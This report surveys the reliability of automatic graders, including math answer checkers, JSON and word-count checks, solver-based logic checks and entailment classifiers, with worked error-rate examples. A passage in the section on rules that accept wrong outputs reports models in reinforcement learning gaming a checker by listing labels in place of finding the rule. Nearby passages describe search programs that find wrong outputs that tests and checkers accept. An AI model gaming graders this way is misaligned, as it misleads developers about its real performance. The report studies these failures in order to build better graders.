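# Reliability of automatic graders for factuality, entailment and consistency in language-model outputs

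## What graders are and how their errors are counted

An automatic grader is a program or model that gives a language model's output a verdict or a score without a human reading it. It may grade the answer to an algebra problem, a summary of a news article or the tone of an email. Human grading is slower and more expensive, and few developers could afford it for every output of every model version they want to compare. Much of what people know about the accuracy of language models therefore comes from automatic graders, which make mistakes.

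Symbolic graders are the simplest kind. They apply fixed rules to match strings, compare algebraic expressions, check a format or run a logic solver. A string-matching checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, as Gupta and Joshi note in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. Trained classifiers learn to grade from labelled examples. An entailment classifier judges whether one text (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), and other classifiers label politeness. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a hybrid, a language model trained only to judge whether a document supports a claim. It writes out its reasoning, adds an explanation for the user and ends with yes or no.

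In a question-answering pipeline, one model turns a piece of the output into a question, another answers it from the source, and the pipeline compares that answer with the original output. An LLM judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) supplies a source document and one sentence from a summary, and tells the judge to pass the sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. It also includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". This presumably makes the judge pass fewer unfaithful sentences but reject more faithful ones, so the judge's error rates depend partly on how the prompt is written.

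Graders also differ in whether they check the output against a reference answer, a source text, or only what the judge model has learned. Their verdicts are used mainly in evaluation and reinforcement learning. In evaluation, the share of outputs that the grader accepts becomes the model's score, so a grader's mistakes distort the published number. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The grader's verdict is the reward, so its mistakes distort the model itself.

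### Truth, support and agreement

For example, a model might summarise the sentence "The council approved the budget after the mayor threatened to resign" as "The mayor resigned after the council approved the budget." Eight of the summary's nine words occur in the source, and the ninth differs only in its ending. But the source mentions only a threat to resign, so it does not support the summary.

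Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and factual consistency is its support by a given source text, whether or not that text is true. The source doesn't support the output's claim that the mayor resigned, but it doesn't show that the claim is false either, since the mayor may have resigned a week later. A claim can also be false even though the source fully supports it. If the reporter made a mistake and the council had in fact postponed its vote, this would be the case for "The council approved the budget". A grader of factual consistency should accept that claim and reject the resignation, even if the mayor has since left office.

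In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied the difference between unsupported and false claims in news summaries. They counted any part of a summary that the article does not support as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not in it. They called unsupported material that happens to be true a factual hallucination. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, so unsupported additions were usually false. That figure probably does not apply to current models, which have far more background knowledge. Even in 2020, the pretrained systems had the highest share of true additions.

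Researchers define "factuality" in different ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some judge it against world knowledge and others against the source text, and that the second definition makes factuality the same as faithfulness. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 graders on 11 datasets, requires support from the source alone, on the grounds that judgments about the real world depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. It uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. A reader therefore has to check whether a "factuality score" measures agreement with the source or with world knowledge.

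Many consistency graders rely on entailment, a relation between two texts. A premise may entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the hypothesis is called neutral. The claim that the mayor resigned is neutral, since nothing in the source rules out that it happened later. A grader of factual consistency should reject both neutral and contradicted claims. An entailment grader that accepts the claim about the mayor makes an error called a false entailment.

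It is harder to decide how much outside knowledge a grader may use when judging what follows from a document. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates a document D from external world knowledge E, and treats knowledge of the language as part of every document. A sentence is supported if D alone implies it. It is fabricated if it does not contradict D and does not follow even from D and E together. Some sentences fit neither definition because they follow from D only with the help of E, and a grader with just two verdicts must still assign them one.

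The premise can be a text other than the one the model was summarising. In FEVER, one of the datasets in *TRUE*, annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, so an entailment verdict approximates a judgement of factuality to the extent that Wikipedia is accurate.

"Consistency" can also mean agreement among a model's own answers, which is a different property. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a typical check. The model first answers a question at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its word choice, and then answers it several more times with the randomness restored. If at least half of the later answers support the first, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The comparison prompt includes the instruction "Ignore factual correctness entirely."

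A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, a question about a pregnant patient while shuffling the order of the answer options. The base version switched between answers, while the instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A grader that measures agreement would pass the dangerous answer and flag the base version's changing ones. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing techniques for detecting hallucinations mostly measure this consistency rather than correctness. On Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, changing the structure of the prompt barely changed the models' accuracy but changed their answers on more than half of the questions.

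### Counting the errors

In this report, "positive" means "accepted". A false acceptance, or false positive, is a wrong or unsupported output that the grader accepts. A false rejection, or false negative, is a correct or supported output that the grader rejects. Counting either error requires labels to treat as the truth. These usually come from human annotators, who also make errors.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, of which the source supports 950. The grader accepts 90% of the supported claims and rejects 70% of the unsupported ones.

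| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Unsupported claims | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 130 claims, of which only 35 (27%) are unsupported, and it misses another 15 unsupported claims. The share of false alarms is high mostly because there are nineteen supported claims for every unsupported one. At that ratio, wrongly flagging even 10% of the supported claims produces more false alarms than there are unsupported claims.

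Applying the same two rates to 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims shows which measures depend on the mix.

| Measure | Definition | 950 / 50 | 500 / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | accepted share of supported claims | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | accepted share of unsupported claims | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TPR and (1 − FPR) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
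| J (Youden's index) | TPR − FPR | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Precision of flags | unsupported share of rejected claims | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Plain accuracy is the most misleading of these. On the first mix, a program that accepts everything scores 0.95, higher than the grader's 0.89. The program's balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its J is 0, as they should be for verdicts that carry no information. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a negative J means that reversing every verdict would raise J. J and balanced accuracy carry the same information, since J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

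Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between two sets of labels, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance if each set kept its own proportions, p_e: kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). On the first mix, p_o is 0.89. Chance agreement is high, at 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.833, because most labels in both sets are "supported". Kappa is therefore 0.057 / 0.167, or 0.34. Kappa nearly halves between the two columns even though the grader is the same.

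In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that judges should be chosen by balanced accuracy. They add that kappa is the wrong measure when one of the two label sets is the truth, because it measures how consistently two annotators label. In a case from their own work, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violated a policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses; Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and on F1, a common average of precision and recall, but A scored higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). Only 32% of the responses A flagged were real violations, close to the 27% in the invented case.

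The argument for J holds for comparing models, because a grader shrinks the true difference between two pass rates to J times its size. But J weighs both kinds of error equally, and one kind may matter more to a hospital that screens summaries of patient records. The precision of the flags still determines how much of human reviewers' time goes to false alarms.

Papers differ on which outcome they call positive. Those on hallucination detection often use the term for bad output, because that is what they want to detect. For Collot and colleagues a positive is a violation, and in *TRUE* it is an inconsistent text. Others, including *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), count acceptances as positive. A "false-positive rate" from a detection paper is therefore a false-rejection rate in the terms used here. J and balanced accuracy are the same under either convention, but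 precision and F1 change.

Many graders return a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold for acceptance. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other over all thresholds, and the area under it (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. *TRUE* reports this area, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but anyone deploying a grader has to choose one.

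### Whose error rate is it?

A grader's true-positive and false-positive rates do not depend directly on the mix of good and bad outputs, which varies widely. In the datasets of *TRUE*, the share of consistent texts ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%. The rates still change with the outputs being graded, because some unsupported claims are much harder to catch than others.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five graders of source support, all from 2024 or earlier, on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for the task, wrongly accepted 9.3% of the unsupported claims in a set of ChatGPT responses and 69.5% in a set of news summaries. This is partly because the graders caught only about half of the unsupported claims when a summary or long answer took most of its word pairs from the source. Graders with similar balanced accuracy can also lean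 towards opposite errors. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse rates. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

A grader's error rate also depends on which model wrote the outputs. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. Judges recognised correct solutions more often on easy problems, and caught fewer errors when a stronger model had made them. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge of this type whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generating model improved. A rate measured on last year's model is therefore likely to make the grader look more reliable than it is on this year's.

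A judge's reliability can also depend on which model's answers it grades, not only on how strong the judge is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge, Gemma 4 31B, grade two models of similar accuracy on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Its J was 0.53 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on those of Gemma 3 12B, a difference well beyond the statistical uncertainty. In mathematics the figures were 0.67 and 0.64. The judge saw only the reasoning, without the final answer letter, while the truth label came from the final answer, so some of its apparent errors may be fair objections to bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. The same procedure applied to both models, though, and a user who had calibrated the judge on Qwen's biology answers would have trusted it far too much on Gemma 3's.

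*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) assigns a separate false-acceptance probability to each wrong output. An average of 0.30, as in the worked case, could mean that each of the 50 unsupported claims has a 30% chance of being accepted, independently on every run. Requiring the grader to accept a claim twice would then cut the expected number of misses from 15 to 4.5. The same average could also mean that the grader accepts the same 15 claims every time and always rejects the other 35, in which case a second run changes nothing. An error rate measured once cannot distinguish these cases. The paper proposes testing the grader on the generating model's own errors, because synthetic errors or another model's errors may not include the ones that both the generating model and the grader fail to recognize.

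Godbole and Jia likewise advise checking a grader by hand for each new domain and each new system. That is feasible for a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning the policy's outputs change during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs.

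## Rule-based and symbolic checks

Someone reading a symbolic grader's code can trace a wrong verdict to the line that caused it. The best-studied symbolic graders check answers to mathematics problems. A typical checker extracts the final answer from a model's worked solution, normalises it, and compares it with a reference answer as a string, then as a number, then as an algebraic expression. It accepts the answer as soon as one comparison succeeds.

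### From "1/2" to a verdict

A rule-based math checker has to find the final answer in a solution and then test whether it matches the reference answer, for example whether "0.5" or "50%" matches 1/2. Until early 2025, the checker for the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, looked for a fixed closing sentence that began "Final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that this checker found no answer in solutions that ended in other words, such as "So it's 1/9". DeepSeek's models usually put their answers inside \boxed, a command in LaTeX (the markup language most models use for formulas), and the checker missed answers written this way too. Hugging Face switched to a new checker, Math-Verify, which also fixed errors in the steps after finding the answer, and re-scored all 3,751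 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, and the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled.

Normalisation removes differences that carry no mathematical meaning, such as spaces or a final full stop. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that two configurations of Math-Verify accept a LaTeX fraction for one half but reject the same fraction with a full stop after it. Normalisation can also remove too much. If a rule deletes percent signs, "50%" becomes "50", which is a hundred times larger. The reference answer goes through similar code, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that parsing it directly can alter the expression. Skywork's developers avoided this by putting the reference inside \boxed first.

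Only "1/2" matches in the string comparison. The numeric comparison should then accept "0.5", as long as the checker can convert "1/2" to a number. The percentage needs its own rule. Some checkers also compare the answer with the reference multiplied and divided by 100, so for a reference of 0.5 they accept 50, but also 0.005. When Xin tried 20 answers with a percent sign, Math-Verify's default configuration accepted all of them and two other checkers accepted none.

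Numeric comparisons also need a tolerance, because a model may round 1/3 to 0.333333. One of Xin's checkers accepts an answer a for a reference r if |a − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |r|. An answer that is off by one meets this condition whenever |r| is at least 10,000. The checker accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with references of 10,000 or more and rejected all 1,081 with smaller references. Its overall false-acceptance rate of 16% therefore mostly reflects how many large references were in the test.

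For the algebraic comparison, a library such as SymPy parses both answers and tests whether they are equivalent, for example by simplifying their difference to zero. This works for x(x + 1) and x² + x, but only if the library can parse both expressions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a checker rejecting n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 because the reference gave the same quantity as the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". In another case, the reference was π/4 and the model's answer was 45°, which is the same angle, but nothing in "π/4" shows that it is an angle.

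Many checkers compare an answer with the reference without using the question, although whether the two are equivalent can depend on it. If the question was "What percentage of the tickets won?", the answer "0.5" is ambiguous at best, because it could mean 0.5% or 50%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rejection of 12/36 when the reference is 1/3 as its example of a false rejection, but that rejection would be correct if the question asked for lowest terms.

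Some checkers sometimes return no verdict. Xin's checker with the numeric tolerance failed to parse 12.7% of the correct answers it received, including every set and every unreduced fraction. The Skywork developers noticed that the PRIME verifier occasionally stalled. If the surrounding program scores such a failure as zero, the user sees only a false rejection.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

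Huang and colleagues measured this on real outputs. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning. They then ran three popular checkers on the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025. They used GPT-4o to label the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). They repeated the test on a general-science dataset that includes physics and finance. The table gives recall (the true-positive rate).

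| Checker | Four mathematics datasets, average | Skywork-OR1, the lowest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The verl checker mostly matches strings, which probably explains why it does worst. Recall was also lower on answers from reasoning models than on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only the stronger models solve the problems whose answers are hard to check.

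Precision, here the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science. A checker with a precision of 0.99 could still accept about 4% of wrong answers if 80% of the model's answers were correct and the checker accepted 88% of those.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied only rejected answers. They had a small DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the expected format but that the PRIME verifier rejected. Two language models re-graded these, and the researchers counted as correct only the 87,000 (38.5%) that both models accepted. A hand check of 200 of those 87,000 confirmed 199. The true share may be higher, since the hand check could not find correct answers that either model had wrongly rejected.

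This number is the share of rejections that were wrong. Cai and colleagues treat it in a figure as a false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that were rejected, though their text describes it correctly. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million answers. If the other 774,000 were nearly all correct and accepted, the false-rejection rate was about 10%. It was higher if many of them lacked the expected format. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

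Xin's audit needed no labels because it rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, for example by adding a line break or changing the LaTeX command for a fraction, so any rejection was an error. Of the four configurations tested, a simple string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project accepted the most rewrites (95.2%), and Math-Verify set to read plain expressions accepted the fewest (53.8%). Math-Verify accepted 79.9% in its default configuration. Its two configurations disagreed on half of all rewrites, so a benchmark score "with Math-Verify" is hard to interpret unless the configuration is known.

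That ranking favours the normaliser because Xin scored each of the four configurations only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. Xin's figures imply that the normaliser accepted about 87% of all 31,266 rewrites, because it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, and that the rate for Math-Verify's plain configuration falls to about 42%.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration, and Xin also concludes that untidy handling of them is the main problem, rather than difficult mathematics. But half of the rewrites were of this kind, and the configuration rejected them about as often as it rejected rewritten sets (37.2% and 37.5%). In models' real answers, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting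 and by differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. In training, each of these errors withholds the reward from a correct answer, which slows learning.

### Checking instructions and formats

Other symbolic graders check whether an output follows an instruction such as "use at most 200 words" or "answer in valid JSON". A word-count check splits the text into words and compares the count with the limit. The result depends on what counts as a word, which the instruction usually doesn't specify. "State-of-the-art" is one word if the program splits only at spaces and four if it also splits at hyphens, so the same text may pass one check and fail another. Word-count checks don't assess meaning, so they would accept 200 random words.

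To book a meeting, for instance, a model may write JSON, a text format for structured data, that names a calendar tool and its arguments. A program can check whether this output parses, whether it has the required keys, and whether the values are right. A call that books the meeting on the wrong day passes the first two checks but fails the third.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured what each additional check catches. Of 500 wrong tool calls, a checker that looked only for the required keys accepted 437. Also checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and adding a check of the argument values reduced it to 187. The remaining calls had unexpected keys, repeated keys (of which a parser may silently keep only one) or JSON buried in other text, and three further checks rejected them all. Ray wrote both the flawed checkers and the program that generated the wrong calls,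 so the results show which check catches which error, but not how often checkers fail in real use.

Ray also ran 80 wrong calls through jsonschema, an existing validator. It couldn't parse any of them, so it accepted none, and we can't tell from this test how it handles wrong calls that do parse.

### Checking logic with a solver

A logic check tests whether a set of premises entails a claim. A program, often a language model, translates the premises and the claim into formulas. A solver then looks for a situation in which all the premises are true and the claim is false. If there is none, the premises entail the claim. In symbols, for a set of premises S and a claim C, S ⊨ C holds exactly when S ∪ {¬C} is unsatisfiable.

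Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, give an example about computer monitors:

- Premise: LabMonitor(LG34), "LG34 is a monitor in the lab"
- Premise: ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)), "every monitor in the lab is cheaper than its original price"
- Claim: Discounted(LG34), "LG34 is cheaper than its original price"

The claim would be false only if LG34 were a lab monitor without a discount. The second premise rules this out, so the claim follows. A solver is sound if it never reports an entailment that does not hold. This guarantee covers the formulas the solver receives, not the text the user wants judged, so a grader that uses a sound solver can still be unsound.

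Ansari and Liza applied this method to P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with step-by-step solutions by human annotators, who cited the premises behind each step. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps and the solver Z3 checked them. Of the 1,305 steps that reached Z3, 230 did not follow from the premises the annotator had cited. When Ansari and Liza ran the check again with all the problem's premises, 191 of the 230 passed. In one of these, the annotator concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The annotator had cited the premise about the man's memberships, but not the premise that he was a German politician.

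Z3 returned the correct result both times in all 191 cases. The grader should reject these steps if it is meant to check whether annotators cited enough support. If it is meant to check whether the problem supports the claim, all 191 are false rejections, caused by giving the solver too few premises.

Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to bad reasoning, 11 to mistranslation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formulas. In one case of bad reasoning, a premise denied that a song was both classical music and from the 12th century, and the annotator concluded that it was neither. So only 21 of the original 230 failures (9%) were reasoning errors.

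Mistranslation can also let a wrong claim pass. Ansari and Liza compared 50 of the accepted steps with their formulas and judged 46 translations faithful. Three formulas were stronger than the text, which is harmless in itself because premises that entail a stronger claim also entail the weaker one. The remaining formula confused a property with an object, and its step may have been wrongly accepted. Because the sample is small, the true share of faithful translations could plausibly be from 81% to 97%.

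These results probably make the method look better than it is, because Ansari and Liza had already removed many defective problems. Among 763 problems with readable formulas, they found 354 (46%) whose premises did not entail the answer the dataset gives as correct. In 45 of these, the formulas used different names for the same thing, such as "cheaper" and "discounted", which a solver treats as unrelated symbols. In the remaining problems, o3-mini produced no usable translation for 143 of the 1,514 steps.

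Contradictory premises cause false acceptances. The solver tests entailment by looking for a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so the solver never finds such a situation and reports that they entail every claim. If a news article gives two different dates for the same event, a logic check that doesn't look for contradictions could accept any claim as supported. Ansari and Liza avoid this by testing the premises for consistency first.

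Formal mathematics has the same gap between formula and meaning. Lean, a program that checks proofs, can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found vacuous statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which lower them.

### When rules accept wrong outputs

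Huang and colleagues write that an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly correct. This is mostly true of mathematics problems whose reference is a specific number or expression, because a wrong answer rarely matches it by accident. But the checker with the relative tolerance accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was a large number. The Skywork developers reported more false acceptances and more false rejections from two older checkers. One of these appears to be the verl checker, for which Huang and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00. Both findings could be right, since the teams tested different answers and a precision that rounds to 1.00 still allows a few false acceptances.

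Rules can wrongly accept outputs, as well as wrongly reject them, when they test a proxy for the property that matters. For example, a tool call can be valid JSON and still be incorrect, and a program can pass a set of tests and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker searched for wrong repairs that the tests would accept. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Wrong repairs produced without such a search presumably pass less often.

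Another of their cases comes from a benchmark in which the model should find a logical rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the model's answer predicted the right labels. Through reinforcement learning, models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Stricter tests do not always help. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair. They conclude that whether a grader tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject outputs depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. The evidence supports this better than the simpler claim that rules are too strict and models too lenient.

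People sometimes disagree about whether a grader was wrong to accept an answer. Ray gave Math-Verify 60 completions that were wrong by a strict specification, and it accepted 10. In all 10, the reference value appeared somewhere in the text, but the model had not marked it as the final answer. Yet Hugging Face introduced Math-Verify partly because the old leaderboard ignored answers without the required wording. An extraction rule loose enough to find the answer in "So it's 1/9" may also pick up a value that the solution mentions only in passing.

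A stricter checker in Ray's test accepted all 40 correct completions and rejected the other 60. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100, while Math-Verify failed to parse 10, so the stricter checker would probably reject more correct answers from models that write less predictably.

### Testing a checker before use

Developers can find many of these errors before a checker grades any real outputs. The simplest test is to compare each reference answer with itself. Xin cites a Hugging Face guide in which a standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own references.

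A developer can test a checker on generated answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. If the reference answer is "1/2", the developer can rewrite it as "0.5", "2/4" or "1/2." and count every rejection as an error, provided that the task allows these forms. Changing the reference to "1/3" or adding one to it produces wrong answers, so every acceptance of those is an error. This method needs no human labels and little computing power; Xin collected 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors. Crashes need a separate count because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer never accepts one, and would otherwise get a false-acceptance rate of zero.

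Ray recommends running a stricter version of the checker on the same cases and reading those that only the looser version accepts. The developer then fixes the rule and repeats the test on new variations, because a fix may cover only the exact wording of the first cases. Ray also had a simple search program submit completions to the flawed checkers and see only the reward. In mathematics, it found a wrong answer that earned the reward within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all 100. The program had an easier task than a model in training because it chose from a fixed set of templates, but a model in training gets far more attempts.

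Generated cases contain only the errors the developer thought of. Most of Xin's scored rewrites change symbols and spacing, but the most common cause of false rejections in Xu and colleagues' audit was ordinary language. It therefore helps to read a sample of real outputs too, including accepted ones, because an audit of rejections cannot find false acceptances. The results apply only to the configuration the developer tested. Xin advises publishing the checker's name, version, extraction settings and software environment with any score.

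## How entailment classifiers grade outputs

An entailment classifier is a neural network that estimates the probability that a premise entails a hypothesis. It works on the texts directly, whereas a logic check first translates them into formulas. Unlike a sound solver, it can't guarantee that its answer is correct, but it can learn that "adds two million dollars for road repairs" supports "includes more money for roads" without anyone writing a rule for that pair.

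### From two texts to a probability

Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI), and its three labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. The network computes a number z for each label and converts the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of entailment is p_E = e^(z_E) / (e^(z_E) + e^(z_N) + e^(z_C)). Training on pairs that people have labelled adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the annotators' label. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

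The result is an estimate of how annotators would label the pair, and it is reliable only for pairs that resemble the training data. SNLI, an early training set, is based on image captions. For VitaminC, a later one that *TRUE* describes, annotators read a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. The two versions often share most of their words, so a classifier can't label these pairs correctly just by counting shared words.

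Graders of factual consistency mostly use p_E and ignore the other two probabilities, since they should reject neutral and contradicted claims alike.

### Scoring a whole summary

A summary usually has several sentences and its source has many more, so the grader needs a way to combine scores. Suppose the source has three sentences:

1. The council approved the budget after the mayor threatened to resign.
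2. Nine members voted in favour and four against.
3. The budget adds two million dollars for road repairs.

The source supports only one of the summary's two sentences, the one about roads. The grader pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and records p_E for each pair. The scores here are invented.

| Source sentence | "The budget includes more money for roads." | "The mayor resigned after the council approved the budget." |
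|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The grader keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting passage is enough, and then combines these scores. Their average is 0.56, so the summary passes a threshold of 0.5 despite the invented resignation. If the grader uses the lowest of these scores instead, the summary gets 0.15 and fails. A classifier that mostly responded to shared words might have scored the resignation at 0.9, and then neither rule would have caught it.

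In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022) took the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged those scores. In their example, the three sentences of a summary had highest scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. When they gave the classifier the whole article and the whole summary as a single pair, it returned 0.91, which makes the unsupported sentence much harder to detect.

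Averaging sentence scores becomes more lenient as summaries get longer. One unsupported sentence among ten can still leave a score of about 0.9. Taking the lowest score better fits the definition in *TRUE*, which requires support for every fact in the text. But then a single wrongly low score can cause a fully supported summary to be rejected. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, independently of one another, this rule rejects about 40% of fully supported ten-sentence summaries.

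Keeping only the highest score has the opposite weakness. If each irrelevant source sentence had a 1% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, an unsupported claim checked against 50 such sentences would pass 39% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore built a variant that uses all the scores. It sorts the scores for each summary sentence into 50 bins by size, and a small trained layer turns the number of scores in each bin into a single score. This raised balanced accuracy on their six datasets of news summaries from 72.1% to 74.4%.

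### Choosing the threshold

Turning the score into a verdict requires a threshold. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a different one for each dataset. For some datasets, *TRUE* reports accuracy at the threshold that maximised √(TPR × (1 − FPR)) on a separate labelled set. Users without labels often use 0.5, which may be a poor choice. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) ran a standard entailment model on answers in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. Claims containing a marked error had a median entailment score of 0.986, against 0.995 for claims without one. A threshold of 0.5 would accept more than half of the claims that contain errors.

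The best threshold also depends on how the verdicts will be used. Godbole and Jia tuned the threshold of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on one model's labelled outputs and used it to estimate how often five other models made unsupported claims. On one set of news summaries, the estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points before any tuning. Tuning for the highest balanced accuracy increased the average error to 14.8 points, while tuning to match the labelled error rate reduced it to 1.9.

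This follows from balanced accuracy giving supported and unsupported claims equal weight, even when unsupported ones are rare. Among 950 supported and 50 unsupported claims, a stricter threshold might catch five more unsupported claims (10%) and wrongly reject another 47 supported ones (5%). Balanced accuracy rises by about 2.5 points, but the grader flags 52 more claims, nearly all of them supported. A developer may accept that when looking for errors but should not when estimating the error rate.

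### Early failures and better training data

Entailment classifiers did badly at first. Laban and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which choosing summaries by entailment score increased the number of errors, and one from 2020 in which a standard classifier reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to the classifiers being trained on pairs of single sentences but having to judge articles. In pilot experiments, the classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

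Splitting the texts into sentences fixed much of this problem for a classifier trained on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs. Its balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole documents and summaries to 70.3% on sentence pairs with the simple rule of averaging the highest scores. A classifier also trained on VitaminC scored 72.1% on whole texts and the same on sentence pairs with that rule, though splitting still added about two points when combined with the trained layer. Better training data could therefore fix most of the problem caused by the mismatch in length.

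Much of the later work has sought such data. FactCC, a 2020 classifier, was trained on a million examples, many of them correct summaries that a program had altered by rules such as adding a negation. In Laban and colleagues' comparison, it reached a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on the human-labelled dataset published with it, and between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five. Real summarisers probably make more varied errors than the rules produced.

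*TRUE* extended the comparison beyond summaries to dialogue, paraphrase and fact verification. Large entailment models and question-answering pipelines did best individually, and combining the two did better still, which suggests they make partly different errors. All the methods did worse on long inputs.

In *TrueTeacher* (2023), Gekhman and colleagues replaced rule-generated errors with errors that models had made. They collected summaries from a range of models, had a large language model label each one as consistent or not, and trained a smaller classifier on those labels. The smaller classifier did better on the summaries in *TRUE* than the large model that had labelled its training data.

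*MiniCheck* (2024) returned to synthetic errors but used GPT-4 to write realistic claims that require the classifier to check every fact and combine information from several sentences. The best resulting model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. *MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets now commonly used to test these graders. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets with equal weight, according to *GauntletScore* (2026).

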